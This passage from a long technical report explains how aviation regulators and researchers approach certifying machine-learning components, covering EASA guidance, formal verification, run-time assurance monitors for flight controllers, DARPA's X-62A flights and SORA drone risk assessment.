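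For safety-related uses, EASA says no data point in the test set should appear in the training or validation sets. This is weak protection for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly identical images. Reserving all footage of some airports for the test set would better test whether a network can recognise a runway that was not in its training data.

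The manufacturer documents the training and must show that it is reproducible. Engineers then measure the network's performance on the test set and check its stability, meaning that small disturbances such as camera noise should not change the answer much. They also test its robustness in fog and snow, on pictures from outside the domain, and on pictures designed to fool it.

EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in development. One such limit from statistical learning theory is

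gap < √{[d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)]/N},

where N is the number of training pictures, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how complex a pattern the model can fit. Suppose d is one million, which is modest for a network that reads images, and N is also one million. At 95% confidence, the formula allows an error rate up to 83 percentage points worse than in training, which is useless. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion pictures.

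A separate test set gives a much tighter limit on the error rate because the limit need not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, about 15,000 test pictures are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. The formula requires the pictures to be independent and to represent the conditions in service. A camera taking 30 frames a second would collect 15,000 pictures in just over eight minutes, but frames from one approach are far from independent.

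One percentage point is also a large margin in aviation. At ten pictures a second, a 1% error rate means 360 wrong answers an hour. The surrounding software can reject many of them by comparing each answer with the previous ones, but this works poorly when several errors occur in a row, for example when the sun shines straight into the camera.

### Moving the model onto the aircraft

Engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller ones. They freeze the weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and may round the numbers to save memory. EASA requires them to set tolerances for any difference in the outputs and to verify that the converted model behaves like the trained one. If an optimisation changes the behaviour, they have to return to the learning stage and assess the optimisation there.

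A one-pixel rounding difference can matter. Suppose each pixel covers 0.01° and the aircraft is 3 km from the runway on a 3° approach. If rounding moves a runway corner one pixel sideways in the image, its apparent position shifts by about half a metre. If rounding moves it one pixel up or down, its apparent position shifts by about 10 metres along the ground, because the camera sees the runway at such a shallow angle. A tolerance in pixels therefore has to be based on the accuracy the landing guidance needs.

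The aircraft's hardware can also complicate the evidence, because EASA's existing guidance covers several types of chip but not graphics processors, whose internal timing can vary in ways that are hard to analyse. At the end, engineers review the verification itself, including whether the test set covered the domain. EASA accepts that they may be unable to explain the model completely, in which case the manufacturer may need to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

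### What mathematical proofs have covered

Testing samples a network's behaviour, whereas formal verification can prove something about every input in a range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was an early success. It examined networks from a version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace about 2 gigabytes of tables with less than 3 megabytes of weights. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its heading.

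Each neuron passes on a positive number unchanged (it is "on") or turns a negative one into zero (it is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear formula, and a solver can check whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns one by one would be impossible, so the method of Katz and colleagues considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to.

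Researchers used a solver to prove that none of the 42 neural networks they checked for this property would report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. One network was also supposed either to keep advising a gentle left turn or to report no conflict when the aircraft were far apart in height, but the solver found a case in which it did neither. The solver ran out of time before determining whether a network could advise a sharp turn when the height difference was large.

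The proofs cover individual pieces of advice and do not show that following a sequence of them prevents a collision. They also work only if engineers can describe the dangerous situation in numbers. This is easy for an aircraft straight ahead, but nobody has a formula that describes every image containing a runway.

For images, researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same when a particular picture changes slightly. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher and colleagues (2024) studied an image classifier that Airbus was developing and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. This finding is useful to a designer, but it does not show that the classifier recognises objects correctly in new scenes.

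Such proofs are very local. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. A proof that lets each pixel vary by two shades in either direction covers about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰ of them, and 15,000 such proofs would still cover almost none. Most pictures both inside and outside the proof are meaningless noise, but a familiar runway seen from a slightly different angle may lie outside it. EASA judged in 2024 that formal methods were promising for robustness but appeared limited to local evaluations.

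### What EASA will accept

EASA classifies applications by how much authority the machine has. The runway examples in the table are illustrations and not EASA's own.

| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | A person decides and acts with the system's support | The system marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2: teaming | The system can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it | The system steers the approach while the pilot watches |
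| 3: advanced automation | The system has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved | The system lands an aircraft that has nobody on board |

The roadmap also has a level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but have no link to decisions (EASA, 2026).

A system's level does not determine how dangerous it is. A level 1 display could kill people if it marked the wrong strip of ground as the runway. EASA therefore also looks at the assurance level, and under its 2024 guidance it will not initially accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, the two highest. Models trained without labelled data can go no higher than level D. Engineers also may not lower the assurance level of items inside the learned component, although they sometimes can in conventional systems when an independent part provides protection.

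Under these limits, the same runway network could be acceptable in one aircraft and not in another. A wrong answer may only increase pilots' workload if they use the network in clear weather to check what they can already see. The limits would exclude the network if it guided an automatic landing in fog, where a wrong answer could be catastrophic.

EASA developed the idea of learning assurance in two projects with Daedalean, the first in 2020. It published its first usable guidance in 2021 and a second issue in March 2024. A third issue, proposed in June 2026, adds level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August and calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

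None of these papers is a regulation. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA intends the proposal to provide common specifications that the agency could later extend to more areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a three-month consultation on a framework for level 1 and level 2 systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

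In September 2026 EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and reported no decision on it. In the meantime, the agency can apply its concept papers to a single project on terms agreed with the manufacturer. This gives companies a route to approval but leaves them uncertain about what the final rules will require.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA also wants to proceed gradually. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and proposes gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to riskier ones. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, since responsibility belongs to the people who design and use it. EASA's references to human-AI teaming don't quite follow that advice, although EASA too holds the person accountable at level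 2. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not give manufacturers a way to comply.

Both agencies rely on industry to write the detailed standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the committee's concerns about existing standards and what a new one would need. The committee has since produced a draft, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324.

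The draft treats the learned model and the software that prepares its data as a single unit, and conventional standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft. It covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and only models that do not change in service. For airborne systems, it goes no higher than level C, the same limit as EASA's. For air traffic control, the August 2025 draft went one software assurance level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance allows, so a ground system could meet the standard and still be unacceptable to EASA.

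The ceiling depends on manufacturers classifying hazards correctly. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which normally leads to level C. A learned component with the same classification would have qualified. The standard would not have corrected Boeing's assumptions about pilots, because its first issue does not cover human factors. The committee has set up a separate group to work on them.

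The draft also treats a machine-learning system as safe if its performance meets agreed thresholds. That works if the thresholds apply to each important condition separately. With only an overall threshold, a neural network that identifies runways correctly 99.9% of the time could still fail on every approach to one unusual airport.

SAE's first ballot on the standard, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in mid-2027, along with an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require.

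### York's safety cases

Researchers at the University of York approach the problem through the safety case. Their method for learned components, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers do the assurance work alongside development and can return to earlier stages as they learn more.

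AMLAS covers much the same work as EASA's process. Like the joint standard, it is designed for supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service. The main difference from EASA's process is that AMLAS requires an explicit argument. Under EASA's objectives, the runway team might report that its pictures passed a statistical test of representativeness. Under AMLAS, the team's safety case would also have to explain why that test is suitable, what it could miss and why the remaining risk is acceptable. An assessor can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

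A persuasive safety argument can still be wrong. A team that has already collected its data has an incentive to choose a test that the data will pass, so EASA wants engineers to set criteria for choosing the test beforehand. An AMLAS case also covers only one component, and Chance and colleagues observe that its safety requirements are always based on the model's performance and robustness. York's companion method, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), extends the argument to the whole system, including what happens when the system leaves its intended conditions. For the runway network, an AMLAS case could support the claim that the network locates the corners accurately, while a SACE case would also need to consider whether the pilot can still land safely when the guidance disappears.

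### Why military rules are behind

By November 2023, military authorities had done less than civil ones to update their rules for learned components, according to Capdevila Llompart's master's thesis, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023). She attributes the difficulty to military missions, threats and certification frameworks that differ from civil ones. An airliner's flights are often routine, but a combat aircraft may have to evade a missile, identify a target or release a weapon.

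She applied EASA's objectives to a camera system that guides a tanker's refuelling boom to another aircraft. This task suits the civil process well because it resembles finding a runway. In both, a neural network locates an object in an image, and the system uses that location to guide a movement. Her thesis then examines the gaps and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement.

The civil process transfers less well to combat. Engineers can estimate how often pilots will land in rain and include a matching share of pictures taken in rain. They cannot do this for an enemy who studies the system and creates conditions missing from its data. A military standard would therefore need to give more weight to deliberate deception than to how often conditions occur naturally. Some military functions could use the civil methods sooner than others, so there is little reason to delay certifying refuelling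 until regulators know how to certify target identification.

### Whether models should change after approval

EASA requires manufacturers to confirm that a model cannot learn in service, and the draft joint standard has the same restriction. The argument for this restriction is that a certificate must refer to something fixed. If the runway network adjusted its weights after each landing, the model used on the next flight would differ from the one that passed the tests.

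Freezing the model also lets a fleet gather evidence faster. If 500 aircraft each fly ten hours a day with the same model, they log about 1.8 million hours a year. If every aircraft learned separately, there would be 500 different models with at most 3,650 hours each, and a good record for one would be weak evidence about the others.

However, a frozen model can become less reliable without changing, because airports change their lighting and markings, and cameras age. Chance and colleagues argue that conventional standards are unsuitable for systems that adapt in operation because they assume fixed requirements, and that such systems need continuous certification as they run. They also acknowledge that a run-time check needs a correct answer to compare against, and that finding one is an unsolved problem. The runway system could compare its result with satellite navigation, but only when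 the satellite signal is reliable.

Much of this disagreement goes away if updates happen on the ground. Engineers can collect pictures of the new markings, retrain the network, repeat the tests and install the approved version across the fleet. EASA's configuration rules and its requirements for reusing models allow for this kind of change. But retraining can alter the network's answers on runways it already handled well, so engineers have to test those again too, which makes updates expensive.

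For now, the case for frozen models with regular, approved updates is stronger. Learning in flight would be worth the extra risk only where conditions change faster than people can retrain and retest a model, which is not true of landing at known airports. It is easier to justify for an aircraft that is damaged or faces a new threat, but there is also little time in those situations to discover that the software has learned the wrong thing.

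### What has been certified so far

Neither EASA's September 2026 account of its work nor the joint committee's published material identifies a learned component certified for a safety-critical function in flight. EASA lists help for aircrew among the uses that companies are exploring. The agencies may have approved a learned component without publicising it, especially for a minor function, but the process does not seem to have produced a public precedent yet.

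Even without a standard, a manufacturer can negotiate terms for a single project, but EASA's limits do not yet allow it to use a network for functions where an error could be hazardous or catastrophic. A machine would have to perform such functions to fly passengers without a pilot. Learned software can still fly on experimental and military aircraft, whose operators have other ways of authorising it.

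## Monitors and backup controllers

Run-time assurance is one way to use flight software that nobody can certify, by certifying the equipment around it. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks how close the aircraft is to danger. If it gets too close, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller that engineers have already verified. Engineers need strong evidence that the monitor, switch and backup work, but the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

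*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. One controller optimises the aircraft's behaviour across a wide range of conditions, while a second, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. Auto GCAS also has a similar structure, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

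Researchers developed the general design, called Simplex, in the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it to systems with many interacting parts. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), engineers have used Simplex to design systems as complicated as those for automated F-16 landing manoeuvres.

Monitors and backup controllers are attractive mainly because the safety proof leaves out the complex controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof gets no harder as that controller becomes more complicated, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. A team could therefore retrain a neural network overnight and fly it the next day with the same monitor and backup.

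ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for uncrewed aircraft but allows for some uses on crewed ones. It adds an input manager to the parts described above. The manager checks data before the monitor and backup use it, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360° or comparing one sensor with another.

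Designers following F3269 set two boundaries: an outer one that marks the limits of safe operation, and an inner one at which the backup takes over. After a takeover, the backup may bring the aircraft back inside the inner boundary and return control to the complex controller, or it may hold the aircraft safely between the two boundaries, unable to return control. If the aircraft crosses the outer boundary, the run-time assurance has failed.

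F3269 shifts much of the burden of certification from the complex controller to the monitor, switch and backup. The more harm a failure of the complex controller could do, the more rigorously these parts must be developed, just as the rigour required of conventional software depends on the harm its own failure could do. ASTM noted in 2021 that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with such complex functions, so a manufacturer that follows the standard still has to persuade its regulator.

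### When the monitor must switch

An aircraft can be within its limits even when a crash is already unavoidable. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time.

The monitor therefore needs two sets of states, where a state includes the aircraft's speed as well as its position. Let A be the allowed states, such as every state in which the aircraft is above the ground. Let R be the recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the aircraft within A indefinitely:

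R = {x : φ(t, x) ∈ A for all t ≥ 0},

where φ(t, x) is the aircraft's state t seconds after the backup takes over in state x.

The monitor checks the aircraft only at intervals, so it must also allow for what could happen before the next check. If checks are Δ seconds apart, let Reach(x, Δ) be every state the complex controller could produce in that time. The monitor leaves the complex controller in charge only if

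Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

If any reachable state lies outside R, the monitor switches to the backup immediately. An aircraft that passes a check will still be in R at the next one, whatever the complex controller does in between, so if it fails that next check, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. This proves that an aircraft that starts in R never leaves A.

Because a computer cannot simulate the backup forever, it can instead simulate a few seconds and check that the aircraft ends in a condition it can safely maintain. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop as a car can, so its backup might make it circle in clear airspace.

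### A worked example with altitude

Suppose an aircraft is at height h above flat ground and sinking at speed w. The complex controller can accelerate it downwards at up to c, and the backup can accelerate it upwards at a. Let τ be the time until the next check plus the time the backup needs to take effect. In the worst case the complex controller pushes down for the whole of τ, so the monitor must switch unless

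h > wτ + cτ²/2 + (w + cτ)²/(2a).

The first two terms are the height lost before the backup takes effect, and the last is the height lost during the pull-up. The table uses invented figures. In the first row, w is 50 metres per second, τ is 0.5 seconds, and c and a are 10 and 20 metres per second squared. Each other row changes one of these values.

| Case | Height below which the monitor must switch |
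|---|---:|
| Starting figures | 102 m |
| Time τ doubled to 1 second | 145 m |
| Pull-up acceleration a halved to 10 m/s² | 178 m |
| Sink rate w doubled to 100 m/s | 327 m |

The aircraft's speed matters most because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of that speed. An extra half-second of computing time also removes 43 metres of usable airspace, even though the backup itself is no worse.

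### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof applies to the aircraft's true state, but the monitor only has measurements. Suppose the altimeter in the first row reads 40 metres too high. When it shows 102 metres, the aircraft is at 62. If the backup takes 0.4 seconds to respond, it needs 82.5 metres even in a steady descent, so the aircraft hits the ground even though the monitor followed its rule. Designers can add a margin for known errors, but they have to detect a broken sensor by other means.

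A bad sensor can also make the protection itself dangerous, as happened when MCAS repeatedly pushed a healthy aircraft's nose down. A failed navigation system might similarly have led Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so it monitors the systems it relies on and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed.

Run-time assurance also protects only against hazards that someone has listed and expressed as limits on measurable quantities, such as height or distance. Attacking the wrong aircraft is hard to express as such a limit, and a monitor that stops a fighter from flying into the ground would not prevent it.

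In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for hazards in a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. For each command in the system, they asked what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, never came, came too early or too late, or lasted the wrong length of time. This method can expose dangers that arise even when every component works as designed.

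Their run-time assurance had to prevent only collisions with the lead aircraft and departures from the test area. The test rules dealt with several other hazards by limiting flights to daylight and clear weather, keeping the aircraft well above the ground and having the safety pilot take over if other traffic came close. Operators in ordinary service cannot restrict flying conditions so freely, so a monitor there would have to guard against more hazards.

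The backup must also be safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. A sudden pull-up could be disastrous while an F-16 is refuelling behind a tanker, so the Auto GCAS requirements prohibit one then, as well as during landing or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. ASTM defines a system's coverage as the situations in which the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it, and the proof holds only in those situations.

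Finally, the monitor and backup have to keep running. The original Simplex design guards against faults in the complex controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that an operating-system fault could crash the monitor or the backup and leave the aircraft unprotected.

These conditions explain why both F3269 and the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues warn against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex controller. Suppose the controller would cause a crash once in 100 flight hours without intervention. To keep crashes to one in a billion hours, the monitor and backup could fail in no more than one in 10 million of those emergencies. If emergencies arose only once in 10,000 hours, the limit would be one in 100,000. Both calculations assume independent failures, and a sensor shared by the controller and the monitor would undermine that assumption.

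### The price of switching early

A cautious monitor prevents more accidents but interrupts more flights that would have ended safely. In the altitude example, it takes over at 102 metres even if the complex controller was about to pull up anyway. Auto GCAS gives pilots some control over this trade-off. Its normal mode has safety margins suited to most flying, and a second mode, for low-level flight, has smaller margins and gives less protection.

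Designers can also give the monitor the complex controller's next command. If that command will hold the descent steady, the switching height no longer has to allow for a downward push and falls from 102 to 87.5 metres.

Another option is to adjust the complex controller's commands gradually. One kind of filter searches for the safe command closest to the one the controller wants. A simpler method blends the two controllers' commands:

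command = (1 − λ) × complex controller + λ × backup.

λ rises from 0 far from a limit, where the complex controller has full authority, to 1 at the limit, where the backup does. If a pilot demands 6 g, the backup commands 1 g and λ is 0.4, the aircraft pulls 4 g.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested blending on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. Over five flights they ran 14 test scenarios with limits on g-forces, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The tests support the mathematical model of the aircraft on which the proof depends. But the system supervised a human pilot, and a learned controller might push against the limits in ways that pilots did not try.

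Researchers disagree about which method is smoothest. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues associates chattering, or rapid alternation between controllers, with switching and recommends filters to remedy it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) attributes chattering to filters, says blended systems are hard to certify formally, and favours switching for aircraft and other machines with limited computing power. F3269 requires a switch that passes on only one controller's output at a time and advises designers to prevent frequent switching. Auto GCAS prevents frequent switching by continuing its recovery until the aircraft is on a clear course.

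Newer designs relax some of the original requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In its case study of groups of F-16s, the checks prevented collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) has the learned perception software and the safety software cooperate to avoid unnecessary takeovers. However, as the two share more, it becomes harder to argue that one error cannot affect both.

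### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the Assured Autonomy programme to develop evidence of safety for systems that keep learning. Shephard Media's *Assured Autonomy programme launched* describes its two main aims as establishing trustworthiness during design and measuring how that trustworthiness changes once the system is operating.

DARPA's programme sought tools to show that a system meets explicit safety goals, with evidence that engineers could update as the system changed. It rejected the common test that autonomous machines should be at least as safe as the human-operated systems they replace. Showing this through trials alone would take impractically many, as Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures illustrate.

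Run-time assurance suits this approach because its proof concerns stated limits and does not depend on millions of hours of uneventful operation. But an explicit goal can still be wrong, or may be right only in the conditions its designers had in mind. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a separate series of workshops with the same name, concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and should ideally adapt as that context changes. The public may also want to know whether the machine is safer overall than a human operator, as well as whether it met its designers' goals.

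### The simulated dogfights of 2020

In 2019, DARPA started a more practical programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), to increase trust in combat autonomy. Its test problem was dogfighting, or air combat at close range. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), DARPA first tested whether the idea was feasible by inviting eight companies to enter software in a series of knockout tournaments, the AlphaDogfight Trials.

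In August 2020 the competing programs flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The result showed that learned software could outfly a skilled person in that virtual contest, but not that it was safe to put in an aircraft, because a mistake that would be fatal in flight harms no one in a simulator.

### Learned controllers in a real F-16

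In December 2022, ACE moved to the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a two-seat aircraft that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights over a few days in which software from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations, which is a good reason to fly before trusting a simulator's results. The programme saved at least a year by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft.

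Several layers of protection made this possible. According to the hazard analysis by Hobbs and colleagues, the X-62A confines experiments to part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres. If an experiment crosses a limit, a safety trip turns off the experimental controller and the aircraft returns to handling like an ordinary F-16. The remaining margin gives room to recover to the onboard safety pilot, who can also disconnect the software at any time.

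The safety trips are a form of run-time assurance, and they let the team change its software quickly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said engineers could update the software after a flight and fly it again within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) adds that the team sometimes loaded new software while the aircraft was flying. Under conventional certification, changes on that scale would mean repeating a great deal of verification.

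The 21 flights ended in September 2023. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A first flew against a real aircraft, an F-16 with a human pilot, that same month. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly notice and correct a mistake in that time, so limits set in advance had to provide much of the protection.

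The safety pilots never had to disconnect the software during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with identical software, having no interventions would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true intervention rate of up to 13% of flights. The software also changed throughout, so the flights are better evidence for the safety arrangements than for any one version of the software.

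Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the X-62A won. The programme's manager said the purpose was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat, and the flights support that claim. They give less support for flying the same software with nobody on board, because a person in the cockpit was the last layer of protection.

### The X-62A since 2023

In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the front seat while software controlled the aircraft. Copp (2024) reported speeds above 550 miles per hour in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. The flight publicly showed official confidence, but a single demonstration adds little to the safety evidence.

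A year later, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A had not yet been tested with real sensors, uncooperative opponents or an enemy's attempts to interfere. The Air Force addressed the first of these in April 2026, when software on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights but does not give the number of failed attempts.

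Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a second set of tests that month, which involved autonomous software from a third party and improved safety rules designed to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits its users have set. The Air Force next plans to give the X-62A a new radar, more computing power and modern data links.

D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme is now flying other modified F-16s with a human on the loop. The programme plans to study combat between several aircraft whose software has incomplete information and meets conditions increasingly unlike those in its training. A monitor will be harder to design for such fights because it must calculate which states are reachable even when it cannot detect every aircraft nearby.

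## Civil aircraft with fewer pilots or none

Unlike the X-62A, an aircraft with nobody on board has no safety pilot to step in if the software makes a mistake. Before it can fly, its operator has to show the regulator that it will not endanger people below, will keep clear of other aircraft, and will behave safely if its radio link to the ground fails.

### Risk to people on the ground

If an uncrewed aircraft crashes λ times per flight hour, its wreckage covers an area A, and D people occupy each unit of land, the expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is at most about

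λAD.

Suppose a small drone's wreckage covers 10 square metres and it flies over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre. The crash area would contain 0.0005 people on average. To cause no more than one death per million flight hours, the drone could crash at most once every 500 hours. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the limit would be once every 50,000 hours. An operator can therefore make a flight 100 times safer for people below by routing the same drone over the farmland instead of the town.

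The figures are invented, but regulators do work towards this kind of target. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, drones should pose no more risk to uninvolved people and aircraft than crewed aviation does.

### Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. An uncrewed aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system, which finds other aircraft, predicts whether their paths will cross its own, and either manoeuvres or warns a remote pilot. Finding another aircraft is easiest when it broadcasts its position by radio, using equipment called ADS-B Out. Many light aircraft don't carry this equipment, so the system has to find them with radar, cameras or microphones.

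The sensors need a long range. For example, a drone flying at 25 metres per second and a light aircraft flying towards it at 60 close at 85 metres per second. If the system takes 5 seconds to confirm a detection, the remote pilot 5 seconds to respond and the drone 10 seconds to get out of the way, the sensors must detect the aircraft 1.7 kilometres away. Letting the drone act without the remote pilot would cut that distance by 425 metres, which gives designers a reason to automate the decision.

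### Losing the radio link

Hills, interference and equipment faults can cut the link between an aircraft and its remote pilot, so designers and operators have to decide beforehand what the aircraft will do if that happens. It might circle until the link returns, continue along its planned route, fly home or land at once. A small drone over an empty field can simply descend, but doing so over a motorway could kill someone. A large aircraft near an airport has to follow a plan that air traffic controllers already know, because they can't redirect it and must move other aircraft out of its way.

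A large aircraft flown by a pilot on the ground must be able to fly safely by itself when the link to that pilot fails. Links fail often enough that the aircraft's response has to be extremely reliable. If the link fails once in 1,000 hours and a wrong response would be catastrophic, the aircraft can respond wrongly to only one link failure in a million and still meet the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It must also avoid other traffic by itself until the link returns.

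### A drone flight assessed under SORA

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) divides drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Open flights need no prior authorisation, while certified ones face rules much like those for crewed aircraft. For many flights in the specific category, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the method in ten steps.

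After describing the operation, the operator finds the drone's ground risk class from its size, its speed and the population density below. For example, a drone that inspects power lines might measure 1 metre across, fly at up to 25 metres per second and cross farmland with 30 people per square kilometre. The table shows some of the values in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s |
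|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The inspection drone starts in ground risk class 3. The operator can subtract one if the drone is unlikely to break through the roof of an ordinary house, because people indoors are protected. This reduction does not apply over large open-air crowds. The drone's final class is 2.

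The operator then rates the risk of meeting other aircraft from a to d. Suppose the rating is b because the drone stays low and far from airports. DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology* explains how operators combine this rating with the ground risk class to find an assurance level. For a ground risk class of 2 or lower, air risk a gives level I, b gives level II, c gives level IV and d gives level VI. The inspection flight is therefore at level II out of six.

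JARUS (2024) recommends safety objectives for each level, covering matters such as crew training, maintenance and the radio link. Higher levels require stronger evidence. The operator must also show that the drone will stay within its planned area, because the calculation does not include people outside that area.

The same drone could need a higher assurance level elsewhere. Over a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre, its ground risk class would be 4 after the reduction for shelter, and its assurance level would rise to III even if the air risk stayed at b. In airspace with an air risk of d, it would need level VI even over empty fields.

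SORA makes the reasons for a decision easy to check, but its categories are coarse. A drone flying over an area with 51 people per square kilometre is put in a higher class than one flying over an area with 49, although the risk is almost the same. An average density can also fail to reflect a local crowd, such as one at a village fair. The UK regulator is working with JARUS to supply updated accident data, so the figures behind the method may change.

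### Flying drones beyond the pilot's sight

The United States approved drones in stages. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) starts its timeline with the first exemptions for individual operators in 2014. A general rule for small drones, Part 107, followed in 2016. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds and normally requires someone to keep the drone in sight, so it relies on a person to spot hazards. The agency amended the rule in 2021 to allow some flights at night and over people, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

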